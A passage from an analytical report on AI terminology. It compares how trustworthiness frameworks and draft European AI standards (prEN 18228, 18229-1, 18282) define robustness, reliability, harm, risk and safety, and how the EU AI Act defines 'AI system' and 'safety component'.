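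In the table, "within" means that an account covers the component under another heading.

| Component | Expert group | NIST | ISO/IEC 22989, definition | ISO/IEC 22989, clause | ISO/IEC vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | Within robustness and safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resilience | Within robustness and safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
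| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Security | Within robustness and safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Safety** | Shares a heading with robustness | Has its own heading | One of 12 examples | No | One of 15 examples |
| Robustness | Yes | Within valid and reliable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | Within robustness and safety | Within valid and reliable | No | No | Yes |
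| Fairness | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Explainability | Within transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Human control | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predictability | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Authenticity; usability | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Three components appear in every column, but the expert group mentions two of them only as details of another requirement. Neither ISO/IEC definition includes fairness, although a job applicant might consider it what a trustworthy hiring system needs most.

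Trustworthiness frameworks treat safety differently. The NIST list includes it as a separate item. The trustworthiness clause in ISO/IEC 22989 has no heading for it, and the standard doesn't define it among its trustworthiness terms either. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* groups the three together.

Researchers study some components of trustworthiness much more than others. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviewed 43 papers from AIES and FAccT, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. Transparency appeared in 21 of them, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and safety and reliability in 3 each. A sample from engineering conferences would probably look quite different.

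### Kinds, parts and related terms

None of these accounts makes clear how a component relates to trustworthiness. The all-and-some test rules out the possibility that robustness is a kind of trustworthiness, because a classifier can stay accurate in any amount of noise and still be untrustworthy if it posts patients' messages on the internet. Product trustworthiness and organisational trustworthiness would be kinds, and ISO/IEC applies the term to both.

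The lists are therefore whole-part hierarchies at best, with robustness being part of trustworthiness roughly as a wheel is part of a bicycle. Even this would not fit ISO's thesaurus rules, which require a part to belong to only one whole, because ISO/IEC also counts robustness as a component of quality. A careful editor would instead link trustworthiness to each component as a related term.

The components also belong to different categories. Accuracy is a property of a system, but accountability, as ISO/IEC 22989 describes it, involves one person or entity answering to another. *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2022), India's adoption of an ISO/IEC report, treats trustworthiness itself as both a set of system properties and an ongoing process in an organisation. A company could follow the process diligently and still produce a system that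 lacks the properties.

### Adding up the components

The trustworthiness lists either don't specify which components are required and how important each is, or they differ on these points. ISO/IEC introduces its examples with "for instance" and notes that different characteristics apply in different contexts, so no component is necessary everywhere. The expert group considers all seven requirements equally important. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary base and says the balance among the rest depends on context.

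The components can conflict. ISO/IEC 22989 warns that being transparent about the wrong details of a system can violate security or privacy requirements. The expert group tells developers to document such trade-offs and to abandon a design if they cannot find an ethically acceptable trade-off. Neither the group nor any other source on this list specifies how much of one component developers may give up for another.

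Without such a rate, a total score depends on arbitrary choices. Suppose an assessor rates two systems out of 100:

| System | Reliability | Privacy | Transparency | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

System A has the higher average, but System B ranks first if the lowest score decides, which would fit NIST's remark that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. The ranking also depends on how the list divides the components. The expert group includes explainability in transparency, while NIST lists it separately. If the assessor splits the last component as NIST does and A scores 40 on both halves, A's average falls to 66.25 and B overtakes it, although neither system has changed.

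ISO/IEC's overview avoids the problem by excluding levels of trustworthiness from its scope. That is reasonable for a survey, but it means nobody can cite the report as evidence that one system is more trustworthy than another.

### Whose expectations

ISO/IEC's definition doesn't specify whose expectations come first when they conflict, which makes it hard to use in place of the lists. An assessor could ask stakeholders what they expect and check whether they get it, but the overview defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it or perceive themselves to be affected. A bank expects its lending model to reject people who are likely to default, while an applicant expects a fair hearing, and a model may be unable to satisfy both.

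"Expectation" is also ambiguous. It can mean a prediction, as when a commuter expects the train to be late, or a requirement, as when a parent expects a child home by ten. The substitution test shows the difference. If everyone in an office expects the old printer to jam, and a log confirms that it jams every day, then the printer meets its stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, but nobody would call it trustworthy. The definition therefore needs "expectations" to mean requirements, and probably reasonable ones.

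A supplier can exploit this weakness by lowering expectations. The overview recommends managing expectations so that people don't lose trust in a system because they expected too much of it. This is good advice when it means telling users which inputs a model can handle, but it would also let a company improve its product's trustworthiness by warning customers that the product often fails.

### Robustness, reliability and resilience

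ISO/IEC 22989 discusses robustness, reliability and resilience under separate headings. It defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results" and resilience as the ability to recover quickly after an incident. Robustness, as in the previous section, concerns maintaining performance when circumstances change.

Another standard from the same committee, *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023), makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability. It also describes robustness as covering "environmental conditions encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability", so each term includes the other. In a thesaurus, this loop would make a search for either term return everything under both.

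*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that the ISO/IEC overview and a 2021 draft of ISO/IEC 22989 treat reliability as part of robustness, whereas the quality model does the reverse. Separate headings are compatible with either order, because a document can list two topics separately even if one includes the other. But the two orders contradict each other unless the words mean different things in them.

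The committee has not removed the conflict. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the draft second edition of the quality model, still lists robustness under reliability, along with faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. It lists safety as a separate characteristic. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026. The draft standard on testing neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), mentions the quality model's arrangement in its introduction but takes its definition of robustness from ISO/IEC 22989.

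The choice of arrangement can change a test report. Suppose the clinic from the previous section tries two products for sorting its telephone messages. Product A almost never crashes, but loses 11 percentage points of accuracy in background noise, when the clinic tolerates 5. Product B loses only 2 points in noise, but crashes three times a week, when the clinic tolerates one crash a month. Both restart within two minutes, which is fast enough. If a component fails whenever anything inside it fails, the tester reports:

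| Arrangement | Product A: poor in noise | Product B: crashes often |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate components | Not robust; reliable; resilient | Robust; not reliable; resilient |
| Robustness within reliability | Not robust; not reliable | Robust; not reliable |
| Reliability and resilience within robustness | Not robust; reliable; resilient | Not robust; not reliable; resilient |

Product A is reliable in two of the reports and unreliable in the third, and Product B's robustness also depends on the arrangement, even though the measurements are the same in every row. A buyer who compares two suppliers' "reliability" could therefore be comparing a result for crashes alone with a result for crashes and noise. The rule that one failure means the whole component fails is also an assumption, since the lists include no rule for combining results.

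Even "reliability" has two definitions in ISO/IEC's trustworthiness vocabulary. The cybersecurity definition is the one above, and the systems definition is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. If the clinic includes background noise among those conditions, Product A fails the reliability test even when robustness is a separate component. A draft standard from the Bureau of Indian Standards similarly treats reliability as a prediction over time, which testers estimate from test results and failure logs, so a single afternoon of correct answers would be weak evidence of reliability in this sense.

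*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors, suggests a practical solution. It puts robustness under reliability but gives operational resilience its own group, because checking that a system performs correctly and checking that it fails safely require different audit methods. The clinic could likewise ignore the headings and ask how much accuracy falls in noise, how many times the system crashes and how long it takes to recover.

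### Trust and reliance

Some philosophers object to the whole list because they think only people can be trustworthy. In a 1986 essay, Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours could use his regular habits as a clock. If he overslept, they might be disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. On this view, trust depends on the other party's goodwill or sense of obligation, while reliance needs only a regular pattern of behaviour.

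The ethicist Mark Ryan applied this distinction to AI in 2020. He considered three accounts of trust: one treats it as a calculation about how someone will probably act, and the other two also consider the person's motives or moral responsibility. Ryan argued that AI can satisfy only the first, which he regards as a form of reliance. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the EU's expert group, also rejected the idea of trustworthy machines. Both worry that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the people who build and sell it. For example, if a chatbot reveals a patient's secrets, the patient has a complaint against the hospital or the supplier.

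C. Thi Nguyen disagrees that only people can be trusted. He describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which people stop checking something and rely on it when they act. A climber can trust a rope in this sense, and can feel something stronger than disappointment if it breaks. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "trust" refers to a relationship between two parties or to one party's state of mind.

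The other crux is whether AI systems are like clocks and ropes, which can be reliable but not trustworthy in the fuller sense. Christiano's account of alignment, in which an aligned system is "trying" to do what its operator wants, already attributes something like a motive to the system. Anyone who accepts that account has less reason to deny that the system could be trustworthy in the fuller sense, although having a motive does not amount to having an obligation.

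ISO/IEC's definition doesn't mention motives, so engineers can use it without taking a side. But they can't just replace "trustworthy" with "reliable". *Update Opacity* (2026) notes that trustworthiness in European policy includes privacy, accountability and human oversight as well as correct operation. A system that consistently leaked private records would be reliable only in the narrowest sense. The critics can accept this and answer that most of these additional requirements are duties of the people in charge, so it is those people who should be called trustworthy.

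### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

In an article about the AI Act when it was still a proposal, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology regulation at Oxford, argued that the EU treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, even though these are separate matters. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, they concluded that the EU had a simplistic idea of trust and was overselling what the law could achieve. People might trust or distrust the wrong systems.

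Suppose a welfare office buys a fraud detector that meets every legal requirement and has a low error rate. An official may accept the remaining risk. But a claimant whom the office once wrongly accused has good reason to be wary, and certifying the new software doesn't address that reason, because the claimant distrusts the office as much as the software.

Equating trustworthiness with acceptable risk also makes the term redundant, because safety in the engineering sense means almost the same thing. Yet every list that mentions safety treats it as only one component of trustworthiness among many. This criticism applies better to the EU's stated aims than to the AI Act's individual requirements, which cover matters such as human oversight and record-keeping as well as the size of a risk.

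Some official vocabularies distinguish trust from trustworthiness. The Australian Department of Industry's glossary defines trust as how convinced a stakeholder is that an AI system will do what it is meant to do, and trustworthiness as the verifiable ability to meet expectations. It also defines calibrated trust, in which people rely on evidence and trust the system neither too much nor too little. With these definitions, a regulator could report without contradiction that a system is trustworthy but the public doesn't trust it.

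### The case for the umbrella term

The best reason to keep the term "trustworthiness" is that a buyer has to make one decision about a whole system. A hospital that installs a secure but unfair product gets both the security and the unfairness. With only separate terms, a supplier could advertise its best result and omit the others. An umbrella term gives the hospital a reason to ask what is missing. NIST makes a similar point when it describes accurate but opaque systems, and secure but unfair ones, as undesirable.

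The openness of the ISO/IEC definition is also useful because a tax chatbot and a surgical robot need different properties, and a fixed list would demand too much of one or too little of the other. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) adopts the definition for this reason and pairs it with packages of evidence. Because the definition includes the word "verifiable", a supplier must show its results, which the definitions of "safe" and "reliable" don't require.

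This defence supports using "trustworthiness" as the heading of a report that gives a separate result for each component. It doesn't support a single score or the bare claim that a product is trustworthy. The clinic's supplier would need to state who expects what of the classifier, which components it tested, what it found and which components it left out. A competitor could then dispute the choice of components, which is difficult if the supplier only calls the product trustworthy.

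## How definitions change as they pass between technical standards

Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU can use technical standards to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. The most useful are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, an authority that doubts the product must then prove that it does not conform. The definitions in these standards determine which dangers a company has to look for.

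Two of the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write the AI standards. The committee borrows most of its definitions. Its draft on risk management, prEN 18228 (iTeh Standards, *AI Risk Management*), takes definitions from the AI Act and at least 15 other documents, including standards for clinical trials and workplace safety.

### How a standard borrows a definition

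A borrowed definition ends with its source in square brackets. For example, prEN 18228 defines a user as a "person who interacts with the AI system when deployed". The source line names ISO 10377, a guide to consumer product safety, with its year and clause number. Next come the word "modified" and a note that the drafters replaced "product or service" with "AI system when deployed".

Most of the recorded changes are grammatical. Standards drafters delete opening words such as "means a" from the AI Act's definitions. They also replace "may" with "can", because in a standard "may" expresses permission and "can" expresses possibility.

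Other changes keep the entries consistent with each other. The ISO definition of a stakeholder includes anyone "affected" by a decision, but prEN 18228 defines "affected" to cover only people on whom the AI system has an adverse impact. The drafters changed the word to "impacted" in the stakeholder definition, because otherwise a patient who only benefited from a system might not have counted as a stakeholder. They also had the substitution test in mind when they cut the end of the Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions, partly "for substitutability".

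A note added to a definition can change what it covers even if the definition's wording stays the same. The draft takes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from the AI Act and adds a note that such misuse can be intentional. The general engineering guide on safety leaves it unclear whether the term covers a subscriber who asks a chatbot for malicious code. Under the draft, a supplier that can reasonably foresee such requests has to consider them in its risk analysis.

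### Risk to an organisation and risk to a person

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are normally those of the organisation managing the risk. The AI Act instead combines the probability of harm with its severity. The supplier of the invented clinic's message classifier would get different lists of risks from the two definitions:

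| Possible event | Risk under ISO 31000? | Risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many clinics as expected buy the classifier | Yes, a favourable one | No |
| A competitor halves its price | Yes | No |
| The classifier marks an urgent message as routine and the patient becomes seriously ill, but an insurer pays all the supplier's costs | Perhaps a very small one | Yes |

ISO 31000 would fully cover the last case if the supplier made patients' health one of its objectives. But ISO 31000 lets the supplier choose its objectives, while the Act's definition applies whatever those objectives are, so neither concept is a kind of the other. Better wording would not remove the difference, because both definitions are clear and serve different purposes.

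In 2024, researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, examined what this meant for the new standards. According to JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, ISO/IEC's work on AI takes "a very different approach in terms of risk objectives and definitions". It tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 therefore could not just adopt the international standards, although it could reuse parts of them:

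| Area | What already existed | What the JRC researchers wanted added |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Standards for other EU product safety laws | A process for AI products that covers fundamental rights and tests whether safeguards work |
| Data governance | ISO/IEC standards, mostly about an organisation's aims | Measures for the specific risks that the supplier has identified |
| Quality management | Some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation | A system that covers the product's whole life and the Act's requirements |
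| Cybersecurity | General controls for computer systems | Protection against attacks on models and training data |
| Transparency | A forthcoming ISO/IEC classification of information about AI systems | Specific requirements for what suppliers must disclose |

The Commission requested a new standard on quality management for the same reason, saying that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match what the Act requires. By September 2024, JTC 21 had also declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributes this to "the specificities of the European context".

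The resulting draft, prEN 18228, excludes risks to organisations from its scope. But JTC 21 has also adopted ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, as a European standard. Europe will therefore have two standards on managing AI risk that define risk differently. A customer who hears only that a supplier "follows the European standard on AI risk" won't know whether the supplier has considered risks to its customers or to itself.

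### Harm without property damage

The draft's definition of harm comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the engineering guide that also supplies the usual definition of safety. JTC 21 removed damage to property and the environment from the definition and added interference with fundamental rights. The definition's source line records both changes.

The new concept is narrower in one way and wider in another:

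| Event | Harm in Guide 51? | Harm in prEN 18228? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient becomes seriously ill because the classifier missed an urgent message | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer reads patients' messages without their consent, and nobody suffers any consequences | No | Yes |
| An AI system that controls sprinklers floods an empty archive | Yes | Not as property damage alone |

The second case counts because the draft defines interference as an impairment of the protection that a right provides, whether or not it leads to any loss or the person knows about it. The draft also notes that the law sometimes permits interference with a right, so "harm" here can include something lawful. An annex covers how to decide which interferences are acceptable.

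A note restores part of what the drafters deleted. It counts damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure as harm if the damage can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights. A flood that could electrocute a caretaker would count. A lawyer might argue that flooding an empty archive also counts because it interferes with the owner's right to property, which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

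Changing the definition of "harm" also changed the definitions that depend on it. The draft copies its definition of risk word for word from Guide 51, so its source line correctly omits "modified". But that definition contains "harm", which now means something else. The source line doesn't show this change, because source lines record only changes in wording. A company that used to assess the risk of a ruined archive can now leave the archive out while applying the same definition of risk.

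### Applying the substitution test to "serious incident"

The following is this report's own reading of a draft that JTC 21 can still change. The draft takes its definition of a serious incident from the AI Act, which includes "serious harm to property or the environment" among the outcomes that make an incident serious. The phrase is easy to understand in the Act, but the draft adds a number after "harm" that refers readers to its own definition of the word, which no longer includes property damage.

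Substituting that entry for "harm" produces "serious injury to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights, to property or the environment". This makes no sense because the entry covers only harm to people, while the phrase is about harm to property or the environment. The drafters combined two borrowed definitions that use "harm" differently, and the cross-reference gives both uses the same meaning.

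Most readers would work out what the drafters meant, and the Act's wording would still govern what a company has to report. But the mismatch could leave a gap in the company's risk analysis. The company looks for hazards, which are potential sources of harm, so under the draft's definition it might never consider the sprinklers. After the flood, it would have to report a type of serious incident that its analysis had left out. JTC 21 could correct the wording by writing "serious damage to property or the environment", but closing the gap would require deciding whether suppliers should look for such damage in advance.

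The entry for "hazardous situation" has a similar problem because the drafters copied it from Guide 51 without changes. It still describes people, property or the environment as exposed to a hazard. Under the new definition of harm, a building counts as exposed when it is near something that could injure a person.

### One note with two meanings of safety

The draft's entry for "harm" also has a note giving two meanings of "safety". According to the note, the word means "the absence of unacceptable risk" in product safety standards and "the protection from harm from the use of the AI system" in prEN 18228 itself.

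The first definition is the one engineers use, which allows some acceptable risk. The second definition doesn't mention acceptable risk, so it leaves unclear whether a system that protects almost every patient is safe. A reader could take it to require complete protection, although the rest of the draft is about reducing risk to an acceptable level.

The draft applies to risks to "health, safety and fundamental rights", but neither meaning of "safety" fits this phrase well. If safety is the absence of unacceptable risk, the standard covers risks to the absence of unacceptable risk, which is circular. If it is protection from harm, it already includes the other two items, because the draft defines harm as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. The phrase probably comes from the AI Act, where "health" and "safety" often appear together and nobody expects them to be separate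 categories.

JTC 21 could have dealt with this ambiguity by giving each meaning its own label. The note at least makes clear that the word has a special meaning in this document, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The draft leaves that to suppliers, who must set objective criteria without being given any levels to apply.

### Copying definitions into the logging draft

JTC 21 sent several related drafts to its members for comment in May 2026. One of them, prEN 18229-1 (also displayed by iTeh Standards), is the first part of the series "AI trustworthiness framework" and covers logging, the automatic recording of events in an AI system. It copies the definition of "harm" unchanged from prEN 18228 and cites that draft as the source. The citation is accurate, but it omits how JTC 21 changed the Guide 51 definition. A reader of the logging draft would have to trace the definition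 through prEN 18228 to Guide 51 to learn that JTC 21 deleted property damage.

The logging draft also borrows "hazard" but changes the note that comes with it:

| | prEN 18228, risk management | prEN 18229-1, logging |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threats | Can be hazards or cause them | Hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm |
| Vulnerabilities | Can cause hazards | Hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm |
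| Source | Guide 51, "modified" because of the added notes | prEN 18228, with no "modified" |

Suppose the clinic's classifier has a settings page with no password. An engineer who follows the risk management draft would probably list the missing password as the cause of a hazard. An engineer who follows the logging draft has to decide whether it is a source of harm, and might list it as a hazard or leave it out. Their lists could then differ, which could affect what the system records, because the events it must log under the logging draft depend on hazardous situations. The difference may be small, because both engineers can return to the shared definition, but nothing in the source line indicates that the notes differ.

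The drafters may have copied the note from an earlier version of prEN 18228, since the logging draft contains other signs of hurried copying. In its note on safety, the cross-reference number after "AI system" leads to the entry for "biometric probe", a sample such as a fingerprint that software compares with stored records. If readers followed that number, safety would mean protection from harm caused by the use of a fingerprint. The two drafts also cite different editions of the same engineering standard for "life cycle", one starting the cycle at "conception" and the other at "inception". That difference probably has no effect, but the wrong cross-reference could confuse a close reader.

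The logging draft also uses "risk" in the phrase "product presenting a risk", which has a different sense. The phrase comes from an EU regulation on market surveillance, which applies it to products whose dangers go beyond what people consider reasonable and acceptable. The classifier always has some probability of harm, and therefore a risk in the first sense, but it presents a risk in the regulatory sense only if that risk is too high. The phrase needs its own definition, as "safety belt" does, because readers can't work out its meaning by substituting the definition of "risk".

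### Risk and incidents in the cybersecurity draft

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, has two entries for risk. One is the AI Act's definition, which depends on "harm", a term the draft has no entry for. The other is "cybersecurity risk for AI systems", which comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and concerns loss or disruption from an incident. A note adds that such a risk involves attackers exploiting weaknesses and causing "harm to an organization".

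CEN-CENELEC name ISO/IEC 27000, the international standard on information security, as the basis for that note, and it defines risk in the same words as ISO 31000. JTC 21 wrote its own risk management standard largely to avoid this focus on organisations, but a note in another draft has brought it back. The focus is reasonable there, since someone who steals a supplier's model can damage the company without hurting any patients. But "harm to an organization" doesn't fit the definition of harm in prEN 18228, which covers people's health and rights.

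The drafts therefore contain three senses of "risk", besides the one in ISO 31000:

| Term | Who or what suffers | Does it include a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (ISO 31000) | An organisation's objectives, which may also benefit | No |
| Risk (prEN 18228) | People's health or fundamental rights | No |
| Cybersecurity risk (prEN 18282) | The AI system, its assets or an organisation | No |
| AI system presenting a risk (prEN 18229-1) | People's health, safety or fundamental rights | Yes; the danger exceeds what is acceptable |

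The cybersecurity draft gives its two senses different labels, which is the right remedy for ambiguity. It also warns that other EU laws define risk slightly differently.

The draft is less careful with "probability". It takes "likelihood" from ISO 31000 and adds "probability" as a synonym, even though the borrowed entry includes a note explaining that ISO 31000 prefers "likelihood" because English speakers often understand "probability" as a strictly mathematical term. A supplier might cite the synonym to justify describing the probability of harm as "low" without calculating a number.

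"Incident" has a narrower meaning in prEN 18282, the cybersecurity draft, than in prEN 18228, the risk management draft. Unless the text specifies otherwise, prEN 18282 uses it only for cybersecurity incidents, which compromise or could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or its assets. If a thief nearly copies the classifier's model, that is an incident under prEN 18282, but it isn't a serious incident under prEN 18228 if nobody suffers any of the listed outcomes.

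The reverse case is less clear. If no one attacks the classifier but it misjudges an urgent message and the patient dies, the death is a serious incident under prEN 18228. Most security engineers would not call the mistake a cybersecurity incident. However, the draft borrows its definition of integrity, "accuracy and completeness", from ISO/IEC 27000, where it applies to information. A reader could apply "accuracy" to the classifier's answers and conclude that every wrong answer compromises the system's integrity. A hospital that keeps one log for all "incidents" should therefore label each entry as a cybersecurity incident, a serious incident or both.

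### Dividing the trustworthiness framework

JTC 21 has also changed what the titles of its standards cover. It originally planned a single standard on trustworthiness, which ETUC's list of projects from August 2024 shows. This standard was to cover five items in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The committee then divided it, and later divided it again:

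| Date | Parts of the framework |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | One standard |
| 2025 | Part 1: logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 2: accuracy and robustness |
| July 2026 | Part 1: logging. Part 2: transparency. Part 3: human oversight |
| August 2026 | Two further projects: Part 4, accuracy, and Part 5, robustness |

In 2025, both the German standards body DIN and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed accuracy and robustness together as the second part of a standard. In February 2026, the working group was about to send that part to the Commission for review, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed transparency as the second part and had no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN dates the separate projects on accuracy and robustness to August 4.

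Some documents still use the old division. In November 2026, DIN listed Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary below that title described a standard on transparency. The risk management draft refers readers to Part 1 for "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but Part 1 went out for comment three weeks later with only the logging requirements.

The subject of prEN 18229-2 has changed from accuracy and robustness to transparency. A supplier could cite the number as evidence of robustness, while a customer who looks it up finds a document about transparency. A history note would prevent this confusion: "Until 2026, Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness; for these subjects, see Parts 4 and 5."

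DIN's project pages give no reason for the latest split. The new arrangement matches the Commission's request, which listed accuracy and robustness separately, by giving each of the five items its own part. Separate parts would also let JTC 21 finish the easier ones first. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that the committee found the terms too unclear to keep together. The committee's minutes might give the reason, but the Commission has refused to release them widely, citing copyright and the protection of personal data, according to the European Ombudsman. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop these documents (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

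### Why the standards are late

The risk management draft went out for comment on May 7, 2026, nearly 15 months after the due date iTeh Standards lists for that stage. The logging draft was more than 15 months late and the cybersecurity draft more than 8. Even with its delay, the risk management standard will have taken just under four years from the Commission's request in May 2023 if it appears in March 2027 as planned. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The delays mattered because the Act's duties had fixed starting dates, some of which the EU has since postponed. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

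JTC 21 spent some of its time on terminology. By September 2024, the working group on risk management had subgroups for terminology, acceptable risk, and fitting the standard to existing frameworks. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a JTC 21 forum that, in late 2025, was looking for gaps and inconsistencies in the terms used by the committee's working groups. This work didn't necessarily delay a draft, especially since a subgroup can meet while other members write the rest of the text.

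The sources that explain the delays give other causes. In 2024, the JRC researchers pointed to the difficulty of reaching consensus on which new projects to start and what each should cover. In November 2025, the Commission told JTC 21 that a shortage of technical expertise was largely responsible. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a notice on StandICT.eu, an EU-funded site for standards experts, supports the Commission's explanation. It describes the committee as "urgently looking for experts" on both subjects.

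Reviews also added work. The Commission found that the cybersecurity draft did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, so its drafters began a comprehensive rewrite in late 2025. The working group on risk management had to go through more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions on comments while also revising the draft's scope. National members rejected the first draft on quality management in a vote that closed in January 2026, and sent 1,288 comments. ETUC's newsletters don't report how many of these requests and comments concerned definitions.

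No source here attributes any particular delay to unclear terms, but it is reasonable to infer that differing definitions caused some delay by adding work. JTC 21 had to write new standards partly because ISO/IEC's definitions did not suit the Act, and writing a standard takes longer than adopting one. But the definitions differed because the aims differed, and even a perfectly clear ISO 31000 would have protected the wrong interests. Disputes about scope may also have included disputes about words. To find out, researchers would need the committee's comments sorted by clause, so that they could count those on the definitions and see how long the committee spent resolving them.

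JTC 21 has since finished the quality management standard, which Portail Qualité listed as published in July 2026. At that time, the standards on cybersecurity, risk management and logging were still drafts, with publication planned for January, March and May 2027 respectively. The committee is also preparing a report that explains the key terms and how the standards fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as informative only, so following it will not give a company a presumption of conformity.

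The measures to speed up the work could leave some faulty definitions in place. Normally, the committee can correct a draft between the public comment stage and the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for the AI standards. If members approve a draft at the comment stage, the standards bodies can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. The phrase about serious harm to property might therefore appear in the first edition even if a reader correctly identified it as faulty in May 2026.

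## The same terms in legislation and government policy

A company may choose not to follow a technical standard, but a regulator can fine it for breaking a law, so legislators have to decide how much of an unclear word's meaning to settle in advance. Road traffic law shows the usual methods. Legislators define "motorway" so that drivers know where the motorway rules apply. They ban "careless driving" without listing every careless act, and let the courts judge each case. Because police officers can't measure danger, legislators also limit speed, which officers can measure. Speed is only a stand-in for danger, so a driver doing 55 km/h on an empty street breaks a 50 km/h limit, while one doing 45 in thick fog does not.

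The EU's AI Act uses all of these methods:

| Term in the Act | Method | What settles a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| "AI system" | Definition | The provider's own assessment, then regulators and courts |
| "Safety component" | Definition, narrowed in July 2026 | Largely the purpose that the provider states |
| "Appropriate" level of robustness | Left open | Technical standards, then regulators and courts |
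| "Systemic risk" | Definition plus a compute threshold | Arithmetic, unless the provider or the Commission disputes the result |

### Defining "AI system"

Most of the Act's duties apply only to AI systems, so a software company has to know whether it sells one. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The system may also adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to, so this part of the definition excludes nothing. Nearly all software turns inputs into outputs, so the definition relies on the word "infers" to separate AI from other software.

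In late 2024, the Commission held a consultation on this definition and on the practices that the Act bans. It received nearly 400 replies, almost half from industry. Respondents wanted clearer explanations of "autonomy" and "adaptiveness", and feared that the definition would cover ordinary software. The Commission took the replies into account in its guidelines, according to *AI Act AI system definition and insurance*. The definition began to apply on February 2, 2025. The Commission released the guidelines a few days later and adopted the final text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), on July 29.

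The guidelines exclude programs with very little capacity to infer, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by hand-written rules, or a tool that forecasts a price by averaging earlier prices. A shop's program that fits a straight line through last year's sales is harder to classify, because it derives the line from data but the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* notes that no list can be exhaustive, so each system needs its own assessment. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* says that the guidelines are not binding and that the Commission plans to update them as new cases arise. A court could therefore disagree with the guidelines about the shop's program.

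### Redefining "safety component"

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. The Act originally defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not explain "safety function". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, acknowledges in recital 7 that the definition was not clear enough for providers to classify their systems.

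According to the recital, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only assist users, improve performance, automate work or add convenience don't qualify, and being part of a regulated product is not enough. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls this a narrower test, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* advises providers to recheck systems they have already classified as safety components.

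An AI system that keeps a lift's doors from closing on passengers has a safety function. A system that predicts which floor will be busiest and sends the lift there is only a convenience. A maintenance scheduler is harder to classify. If its maker sells it as a way to cut repair costs, it has no safety function, but the part of the definition about dangerous failures would probably still cover it, because a missed crack in a cable could injure passengers.

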